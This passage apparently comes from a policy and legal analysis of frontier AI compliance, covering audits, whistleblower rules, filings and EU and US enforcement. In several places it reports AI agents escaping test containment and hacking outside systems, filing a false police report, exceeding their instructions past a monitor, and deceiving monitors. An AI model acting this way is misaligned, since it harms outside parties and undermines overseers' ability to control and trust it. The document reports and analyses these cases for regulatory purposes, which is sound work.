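2. It gives an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. It works with an independent external "auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. It names an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal and external auditors.

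The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight, and NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

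The second and fourth steps could still change how some companies work, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored received no points for internal audit. The effect of the external step is less certain. Under the wording "auditor or evaluator", one company could hire an accounting firm to read its records while another hires a laboratory to attack its safeguards, and both could report success without having done comparable work. According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

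State law could give the promises some legal force. SB 53 prohibits developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, which could include falsely claiming that an outside auditor checks their controls.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, each company chooses and pays its auditor and can pick another the following year. The ban on fees tied to results does not remove this conflict of interest, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The small market adds to the pressure. If the law covers five to eight companies, as Brookings estimated for California, an auditor with two equally large clients among them would lose half its income from those companies if one replaced it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the December panel that lawmakers there are considering how to prevent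 such conflicts if they make audits mandatory, Keith reports.

The most direct remedy is for the state to assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering its act among large developers, so it could collect audit fees the same way. But officials would need enough expertise to choose well, and companies would have to open their most sensitive records to a firm they had not picked. Assigning auditors would also require expanding government a little, and Fiefia says Utah lawmakers want to introduce audits without doing that.

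States could instead make developers change auditors every few years, forbid auditors to sell other services to the same client, or restore the 12-month limit that California dropped. Changing auditors regularly would lose much of what each had learned about a complicated company, and with so few firms available, a developer might run out of eligible ones. A ban on other services would probably have fewer drawbacks, and for paid testing it is overdue. The Illinois act bars a "financial interest", which may not cover an ordinary contract, so a firm paid to test a model in March might be able to audit the same company in December and judge whether its own test had been adequate.

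### Finding experts and letting them in

Many of the people who understand frontier model safety work for the developers, used to work for them or earn fees from them. Accounting firms have long experience checking records and managing conflicts of interest but little in AI safety, while specialist evaluators tend to know AI safety but have less experience with audits. Illinois's rule lets an audit firm contract with technical experts instead of employing them, which makes joint teams possible. The firm should still disclose whether those experts also work for the developer.

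Business groups argue that the field is not ready. Citizen Portal, whose account of a legislative hearing appears to be machine-written, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would create distrust. A supporter of the bill answered that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. The comparison helps explain why outside checks are useful, but it also supports the Chamber's point, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply. Cooley notes that AI audits require harder judgments about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. Still, finished standards could take years, and auditors can check dates and test logs without them.

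Limited access may hinder the first audits more than limited expertise does. A developer has good reason to stop outsiders from copying details of its security, but an auditor that cannot keep evidence will struggle to defend its opinion later. One compromise is to store sealed copies of the evidence at the company, where neither side can alter them alone. Time is also scarce. Apollo Research, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra for three days. A legal minimum for the time auditors get would help, but it would delay releases if it applied to tests before launch. It would be much less of a burden for annual audits, which do not have to hold up a product.

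Even with better access, auditors cannot properly test a vague promise. If a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, an auditor can confirm little more than that someone at the company thought them appropriate. Strict audits could encourage such wording, because vague promises are easier to meet. Illinois auditors can discourage it by listing each commitment that was too vague to test, since the act lets them recommend improvements when they report a deviation. The state could require that list in every report, including favourable ones.

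### Reading a clean opinion

The outside auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. Even when they do, a model can do something they were not designed to catch, though customers, investors and politicians may take a favourable audit as proof that the model is safe. Mark Zuckerberg described the assurance more broadly after signing the accord, writing that its controls and audits should give people more confidence that each lab's technology "will work as intended", as quoted by The Western Journal.

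California has guarded against this more carefully than Illinois. Its agency must state prominently that publishing criteria for auditors does not mean the state recommends any AI system. Illinois could require similar wording in the summary that each developer publishes, along with a list of what the auditor did not examine. In the hacking example, the developer would have to state that the auditor checked whether the company ran its test on time but did not assess whether the test could detect a dangerous model. Developers might find a report with that sentence less useful for reassuring customers, and some would buy no more auditing than the law requires. That drawback is tolerable in Illinois, where the audit is compulsory, but more serious in California, where developers can decline to buy one.

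## Organising compliance inside the company

A safety framework commits the whole company, but particular people have to run the tests, sign the decisions and send the reports. National Law Review advises developers to assign an owner to each commitment. Without an owner, engineers may assume the lawyers are tracking a deadline while the lawyers assume the safety team is. California lets each developer choose its own "internal governance practices", which it must describe in its framework and follow, whereas the EU Code is much more specific.

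### Dividing responsibility

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four responsibilities for signatories to allocate. The table applies them to the invented hacking clause from the section on frameworks, in a case where a model has taken over seven of the 20 test networks.

| Responsibility | Who can hold it | What they would do about the hacking result |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the risk | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | Apply the safeguards and delay the launch until they work |
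| Supporting and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Check the test and advise whether the safeguards are strong enough |
| Giving assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Check that staff followed the procedure, and tell the board |
| Overseeing | A board committee or another independent body | Question the executives about the decision |

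The Code presumes that a signatory with this structure has met its commitment to define responsibilities, though it also accepts other structures that suit the company. The head of research is responsible for the risk because he or she can change how the company trains a model. But the head of research also wants the model to launch, so the Code assigns monitoring to a second executive who has no product to launch.

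Signatories also promise that their boards will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to these people. Computing power matters because a risk team that has to borrow chips from the research team can test a model only when the research team agrees.

Someone also has to be responsible for the filings as a whole. A Mondaq checklist for company lawyers recommends that a single executive be responsible for compliance and accurate reporting, and that the general counsel review the framework, transparency reports and incident reports. That executive can track the deadlines while the people responsible for individual commitments supply the facts.

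### Who can stop a release

The Code requires a company to describe in its Model Report how it decided whether a model's risk was acceptable, but does not specify who makes that decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk assessment. At OpenAI, the leadership decides whether to follow the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the company announced in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a launch. In both companies, people with commercial responsibilities take part in the final decision, so the safety staff need a way to reach the board if they are overruled.

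A lawsuit against xAI describes what can happen without a dependable check. Devin Kim, a former engineer, claims that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* quotes his complaint as saying that the co-founder Jimmy Ba "would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one", and that Elon Musk had to intervene. The complaint also accuses Ba of misrepresenting measurements to avoid checks that EU law required for the model Grok Code 1. These are one side's allegations, and neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had commented when Financial Express published its report. If the allegations are true, xAI depended on its owner to intervene personally, which he cannot do for every release.

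A company could make the check more reliable by building it into the release system, so that no model could be published without the risk officer's signature. The chief executive could override this requirement, but only in writing and with notice to the board committee the same day. An absolute veto would give the risk officer more formal power, but it would also give the chief executive a reason to appoint someone unlikely to use it.

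The company also needs somebody who can withdraw a model at short notice. The order to suspend Fable 5, for example, reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon. Whoever has this power should have a deputy, and both should have practised using it.

### A year of filings

Suppose a large developer releases four frontier models in 2027, sells them in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU Code. It must send both states summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. New York's guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, National Law Review reports. California accepts other reasonable schedules, so the company uses New York's dates for both.

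| Date | What the company files or publishes | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2027 | Transparency report and EU Model Report for the first model | 2 |
| 30 April | Internal-use summaries for January to March, to Cal OES and DIGIT | 2 |
| 18 May | Transparency report and Model Report for the second model | 2 |
| 30 July | Internal-use summaries for April to June | 2 |
| 17 August | Transparency report and Model Report for the third model | 2 |
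| September | Yearly review of the safety framework | 1 |
| 30 October | Internal-use summaries for July to September | 2 |
| 16 November | Transparency report and Model Report for the fourth model | 2 |
| 30 January 2028 | Internal-use summaries for October to December | 2 |
| Total | | 17 |

The table counts one transparency report per model because, according to Morrison Foerster, California and New York require identical ones. The two summaries for the last quarter are part of the year's work but are due in 2028. The October and January deadlines fall on a weekend, so a careful company would file on the Friday before.

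Seventeen is a reasonable planning figure, but the actual number could be lower. The framework review leads to a publication only if the company changes the text materially. The Code also allows one Model Report for several models if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others.

In practice the total is likely to be higher. EU law also requires the company to notify the Commission when a model passes the computing threshold and to publish a summary of its training content. For four new models, these two duties could add eight items and bring the total to 25. Illinois's law also covers internal-use summaries. Incidents and substantial model updates would add more reports.

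This company might never reach the Code's six-month deadline for updating a Model Report, because it releases a new model every three months and each may be more capable than the last. If the fourth model remained its most capable for six months and changed in that time, an update would be due in May 2028.

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and renew their disclosure statement every two years, or earlier if they transfer ownership of a model or the reported information changes materially. A merger could therefore require an unscheduled filing.

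Each date also needs earlier internal deadlines. If the 18 May launch requires two weeks for outside testing and one week for review, the company has to settle on a final version of the model by late April. A signatory that runs late may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days after it was due, but only if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company can postpone some of the paperwork, but it can't postpone deciding whether to accept the risk, because the interim report must already justify accepting it.

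### The evidence behind one filing

On 30 July, the company in the example files its summary for April to June. Suppose the summary makes three factual statements about the coding agents its employees use.

| Statement | Evidence in the file | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff gave the agents 200,000 tasks | The database query, the date it ran, and a list of systems it did not cover | Head of engineering |
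| The monitor found 12 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | Logs of the 12 cases, the reviewers' notes, and a test in which the monitor caught 40 of 50 planted violations | Chief risk officer |
| No agent had access to model weights | A weekly list of each agent's permissions | Head of security |

The evidence supports the first statement if the query covered every system the agents used. The second statement is accurate as worded, but the company should not write that there were only 12 cases. The monitor caught only 80% of the planted violations, so 12 detected cases suggest about 15 in total.

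The third statement goes too far, because an engineer could have given an agent access on a Tuesday and removed it that Thursday without either change appearing in a weekly list. The head of security should either find a continuous record of permissions or write that none of the weekly checks found such access. California's ban on misleading statements appears to cover this confidential summary, because the ban is not limited to published documents.

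The file should also contain the drafts, the comments on them, the signed approval and the receipt from each office. If a safety researcher's warning appeared in a draft but not in the final text, the file should include a note on why it was removed. The note can help show that the company acted in good faith, which is part of its defence if a statement later proves wrong.

A Code signatory keeps its technical documentation on a model, including its evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. For the model released on 16 February 2027, that means until at least February 2037. California's five-year rule for redacted material is shorter, so one ten-year policy would satisfy both. The Code also lets signatories wait to gather the records of their decisions until the AI Office asks for them. Waiting is risky, because after a few years the people who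 made a decision may have left and the company may have replaced the software that held the records.

### Employee reports under SB 53

The people who prepare these filings are often the first to know when one is wrong. California's SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which AGORA's copy of the act defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This almost certainly includes someone who tests models for hacking ability, but probably not a product engineer who finds logs of a model deceiving its monitors.

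The act protects a report if the covered employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, foreign regulators, or Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the company's own incident reports.

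California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. The gap is in protection for reporting conduct that is dangerous but legal. If a company follows a weak framework exactly, a product engineer who warns officials about the danger may have no violation to report.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also criticises the act but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

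Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company and to receive monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. To update someone whose name it does not know, the company needs a two-way system, such as an online mailbox that the employee opens with a code. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director accused in the report.

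The act requires all frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights in one of two ways. They can either display a notice in every workplace, give new staff the same information and remind remote staff periodically, or send each covered employee a written notice once a year and obtain an acknowledgement. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes both the posting and the yearly letter as mandatory, and for all employees. This goes further than the act, but it is a sensible policy because it spares the company from deciding who is covered.

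The burden of proof in a retaliation case favours the employee. Suppose a tester tells the Attorney General on 1 March that the company skipped a required test, and the company dismisses her on 20 March for poor performance. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The timing would help, though an angry email from her manager would be stronger evidence. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Critical performance reviews could support its case, but any written after 1 March would carry much less weight.

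If the tester wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. It can also grant a temporary order before trial if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should give the first indication of whether anyone uses these rights.

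### Confidentiality agreements

AI companies have good reason to require employees to keep secrets, since a few pages about a training method may be worth a great deal to a competitor. But SB 53 bars developers from entering into or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. An agreement that bans all discussion of unreleased models with outsiders could therefore break the law as soon as a covered employee signs it, even if the company never enforces it.

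The remedy is a short exception in plain language:

> Nothing in this agreement stops you from reporting a danger to the public or a violation of law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can act on it.

The company should add this to employment contracts, severance agreements and internal policies. A policy that makes staff ask the communications team before they talk to any official would cause the same problem as a contract with that requirement.

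The exception does not let an employee publish trade secrets or give them to a journalist, because SB 53 protects only reports to the listed recipients. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. An employee who works on classified tests may therefore have less protection than other employees, and should get legal advice before reporting outside the company.

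### Connecticut, New York, Europe and contractors

Connecticut's law, announced on 2 June 2026 (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026), protects whistleblowers in much the same way as California's. It bars developers from penalising staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks and who reasonably believe that the company is endangering the public. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it also covers anyone who meets the state's existing definition of a whistleblower.

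Connecticut requires more than California once a developer receives a report. The developer must investigate and take immediate action to eliminate a danger, according to Holland & Knight (2026). California's SB 53 requires the company to report on its investigation but does not expressly require it to fix the problem. But Connecticut does not require safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), so an employee there has fewer written commitments to judge the company by.

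New York's RAISE Act has no comparable whistleblower protection. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, called this a "big distinction" from California's law in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Employees in New York must rely on whatever protection general employment law provides. Members of the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT, and employees presumably can too, but that does little to help those who fear being fired for reporting.

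In Europe, the AI Office has a Whistleblower Tool for "people working with providers" of AI models, which seems broad enough to include contractors. The European Commission promises secure, confidential handling, but its announcement sets no deadline for a reply and does not mention protection from dismissal, which depends on the EU's whistleblower directive and national laws. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for a channel with response deadlines and clear rules on trade secrets. The Code lists yearly notices and non-retaliation only as examples of a healthy risk culture, so an employee could not easily enforce them.

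Contractors have the weakest position in California because SB 53 protects only employees. Yet a developer may rely on outside specialists to attack its safeguards, and they can see a failure as clearly as its own staff can. The Code partly fills this gap for independent evaluators who test models after release. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow rules on security and personal data. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

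A developer could close most of these gaps by opening its reporting channel to everyone who works on its models and promising in each contract not to retaliate. It would receive more trivial reports, but it could sort those quickly, and it would no longer have to decide whether someone meets a legal definition before considering their report.

### How compliance breaks down

Lawyers often learn about an event too late because the people who discover it work in engineering or customer support and may regard it as a software fault. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought on behalf of that group and three other non-profits, alleges that AI agents have submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and tried to hack a university's digital library. A librarian who wants to complain will probably write to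 the company's general support address. If the support staff have no instructions to pass such messages on, the legal team may first hear of the event from a reporter.

Vivek Mohan, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that having ways to escalate incidents to the right level of management is a "day one" obligation. SB 53 does not define "discover", and the Mondaq checklist advises companies to define it before a deadline depends on it. National Law Review suggests simulating an incident to check whether staff recognise a reportable event and can reach someone with authority. A simulation at the weekend would test this better than one during working hours.

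Claims that nobody can substantiate often start out accurate. A researcher writes that a filter blocked 97% of attacks in one test, a manager shortens this to "blocks 97% of attacks", and an executive tells a conference that the model is safe from misuse. OpenAI's three different figures for what seems to be one hacking test show how easily numbers get repeated without the conditions behind them. The company can reduce this risk by keeping a list of approved claims, each linked to its evidence, and requiring speakers to choose from it.

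Deadlines make vague claims and rushed tests more likely. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, warns developers not to "wait until a week before it is due and just mash something together" when they write a framework. Developers face the same temptation before a launch, when the sales team has promised customers a date and the last test goes badly. The Code recommends incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. In practice, a safety manager's bonus should not depend on launching on time.

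Kim's case combines this pressure with the risk of retaliation. He says Ba dismissed him in mid-September 2025, before he could present his safety findings. SB 53 only took effect in January 2026, so he relies on California's older whistleblower protections. Even under SB 53, he might not count as a covered employee. He led the development of research tools, and a court would have to decide whether his work on safety and bias made him responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents.

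### What compliance costs

No frontier developer appears to have published how much it spends on complying with these laws. Lawyers who earn fees by advising the companies on compliance call the rules burdensome but don't give a figure.

New York has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. But large developers share the cost of administering the disclosure rules. If five to eight companies had to split the whole budget equally, each would pay between $1.3 million and $2.1 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $2.1 million is about 0.4% of revenue. It is a much smaller share for the leading developers.

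The companies' own paperwork is probably affordable as well. If each of the 17 scheduled items took ten people two weeks, the total would be 340 person-weeks a year, or about seven full-time staff. At $500,000 each, they would cost $3.5 million, or 0.7% of $500 million. These inputs are guesses, and the estimate excludes the testing itself, which takes scarce experts and computing power. The leading developers did much of that testing before any law required it, so the extra cost to them is smaller than the total. A new frontier developer would have to build the whole system at once.

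Regulators are also still hiring. DIGIT announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman was formerly general counsel of a company that sells compliance software, and WRFA reports that he joined existing staff from the Department of Financial Services. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. They have an interest in seeing their own rules enforced, but the office does need staff who can read Model Reports critically, because each developer that follows the example calendar would send it four detailed ones a year.

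## Answering information requests, investigations and orders

Regulators can also ask for information that developers don't include in their scheduled filings. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. In late November, it was still gathering information. American investigators can demand answers too, but many rely on general consumer protection law.

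### The EU procedure step by step

| Step | What the Commission must show or do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Nothing, because the step is optional | Explain itself and offer remedies |
| Request for information | State the legal basis, purpose, contents and deadline | Question whether the information is necessary, or ask for more time |
| Evaluation of the model | Consult the AI Board of member states, and either lack information or have a systemic risk to investigate | Question the terms of access and the experts' independence |
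| Request for measures | Show that the measure is necessary and appropriate | Dispute the need, or offer binding commitments |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The same | The same |
| Fine | Send preliminary findings and hear the developer | Reply in writing, see the file and go to court |

The Commission can skip steps. For example, it can fine a company for not answering a request without testing a model.

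A dialogue with officials lets a developer learn what worries them and show that it has already fixed the problem. During talks about measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and end the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition cases in which companies change their conduct without a finding that they broke the law. The Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks a binding commitment, so a developer should promise only what it can deliver.

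The European Commission's *Article 91* lists what a request for information must contain, including a warning about fines. A company's lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer that needs more time has to ask before the deadline and give reasons. It has to file electronically with a certified signature, and the Commission treats a document as received only on the day it sends an acknowledgement. A file that will not open counts as not received, although the sender gets a chance to correct the problem.

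Unlike EU competition law, Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish a simple request for information from one made by formal decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another, and that the company then risks a fine. The Act does not guarantee this second request, so a developer should not count on it.

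### Why a bad answer is punishable in itself

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to breaking the Act's main rules and to giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or through negligence. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing information or access, but the article contains no such limit.

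The equal limits make sense because the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. If hiding a violation carried a much smaller fine than the violation itself, a company in serious trouble might hide it.

Suppose the AI Office asks how often a developer's models reached outside systems during tests in 2026, and the developer has so far checked a random 10% of the test runs and found one case. The developer should report that case, explain how it chose the sample and say when it will finish checking the rest. Answering only "one" would be incomplete, because the sample suggests about ten cases in total. The developer should also suspend any automatic deletion of logs, since the AI Office may ask for them next.

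A company may also have to prepare its staff for questions. The Commission reserves the right to interview employees during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Lawyers can explain the process to an engineer beforehand, but suggesting what to say may turn an honest mistake into a misleading answer.

### Testing and restricting a model

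Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the developer's answers are insufficient to assess compliance. The office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

The Commission's power to demand access to a model goes much further than the voluntary testing in Britain and the United States. Its decision can require access to the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model, up to the full access that the developer's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed so that a company can't obstruct the test with a slow connection. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

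Switching off logs protects the testers' methods but makes it harder for the developer to notice if the model starts attacking something outside the test, as models did during UK AISI's tests in July. A developer could reasonably ask the Commission to keep its own logs, or to allow an emergency monitor that records only the model's outside connections.

The developer can also object to an outside expert. The Commission must consider whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the past 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The objection succeeds only if the developer "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, so the developer should raise conflicts early and document them.

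Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a developer take measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this second request is more drastic, the article does not expressly require an evaluation first. A developer could still argue that withdrawal is neither necessary nor appropriate if nobody has tested the model.

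The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to a public interest such as health, and the evidence on its face shows a breach of the Act. A developer should therefore have a specific allegation to dispute, which Anthropic says it did not receive when the US suspended Fable 5.

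### Defending against a fine

The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings before fining it. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. It can ask to see the file at this stage, but not earlier. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the rest of the file, so the engineers who know the model best may not see all the evidence. A developer that starts looking for an outside expert when the findings arrive could lose much of its time to reply.

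When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the company made under the EU Code. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information or invitation to a dialogue restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years. Time spent in court extends these limits. If a developer gave a false answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission could fine it until 2032, or as late as 2037 if further action restarted the period. This is another reason to keep records for ten years.

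### The first requests

Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act had not yet taken effect. Around the same time, a Commission official said the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

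The first formal requests followed within weeks. On 26 August, Euractiv reported that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It did not ask every developer, because it was already in close contact with some.

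The Commission also asked about copyright in requests to more than 30 companies that had failed to publish the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those under review. It says the 30 replies were about safety and security, but Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, links that number to copyright.

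In October, the agents' attacks became part of the inquiry. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, who had not verified the account, Euronews reported that both companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office found them insufficient.

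On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI could answer that last question with its experiments on monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

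Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions, but Google would be wise to prepare answers too.

ECO reports that Virkkunen said in November that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that investigations are also possible. Her wording suggests that the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings, so press reports of an EU "investigation" can make the case seem further along than it is. All the companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. Neither a request for information nor a follow-up question is a finding that a company broke the law.

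### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research and development leaves the Commission without authority over testing. A Commission official agreed, but only while a model stays inside the test, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official thought the Act began to apply when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and affected the EU market.

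The lawyers' reading fits the wording better. A company normally places a model on the market by offering it to customers, and a model that breaks into someone's servers has not been offered to anyone. The Commission's reading would also prevent a developer from knowing before a test whether the Act would apply, because that would depend on whether its containment failed.

The official's reading fits the purpose of the rules better. If the exemption still applied after a model escaped, the law would not cover one of the clearest examples of loss of control.

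One of the models involved in the attack was probably already on sale, in which case the inquiry into OpenAI may not depend on this question. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48.

Internal use might also bring an unreleased model under the Act. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that a company can't assume a model is exempt just because it never leaves the company. For instance, if OpenAI's staff had used the unreleased model to help run ChatGPT, the Commission might treat that use as essential to a service for others, and it would be hard to describe the model as purely experimental.

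A developer that disputes whether the Act covers its model can answer the questions and state its objection in the same letter. Refusing to answer would be riskier, because the company could be fined if a court later sided with the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell other models in the EU, so the AI Office can ask about their security and testing practices anyway. The dispute will matter much more if the Commission tries to punish a company for what an unreleased model did, and only the Court of Justice could then settle it.

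### Investigations in the United States

In the United States, several authorities can ask about the same incident under different laws. ECO reports that Virkkunen said several states are already investigating.

California's Attorney General has not said whether the office is investigating the Midas Project's allegation under SB 53. The consumer protection laws that state attorneys general cited in their August letter to OpenAI are broader. Officials can use them to question a company's public claims about safety even if an incident does not meet SB 53's narrow definition.

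New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has begun preparing for the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January. In September her office issued an alert about a portal where tech workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reports. She announced her AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The unit will probably have to rely on older laws for anything that happened in 2026.

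The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios. A congressional committee can hold public hearings and compel testimony, and knowingly lying to it can be a crime, but it cannot fine a company for an unsafe model.

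A developer facing several inquiries needs to prepare every answer from one agreed chronology linked to the original logs. The answers will still differ, because the AI Office wants to know which incidents affected Europe, while a state attorney general may ask about residents of that state. If the developer reports four incidents to one office and three to another, it should explain the difference before an investigator discovers it.

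### Do the penalties deter?

Maximum fines differ enormously between Europe and the United States. The table compares them for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual turnover | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
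| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |

If this company earned an extra $20 million by skipping a two-week test that its framework requires, it would still be $19 million ahead after paying California's maximum penalty for one violation. In the EU, it would expect to lose money by skipping a required test for the same gain if it thought it had more than a one-in-five chance of a $100 million fine, which is a sixth of the maximum.

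The American penalties could grow if a court counted each day of sale as a separate violation. SB 53's maximum would then be $90 million over 90 days. Even New York's higher maximum for a single violation is trivial for a company of this size.

The risk to their reputation probably deters the largest developers more than American fines do. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no state or EU rule required it to. Fear of lawsuits and new laws, and concern about the model itself, may also have contributed. But this risk deters violations only if the public hears about them, and incident reports in California are confidential. Even a small penalty is therefore useful if it comes with a public finding that the company broke its commitments.

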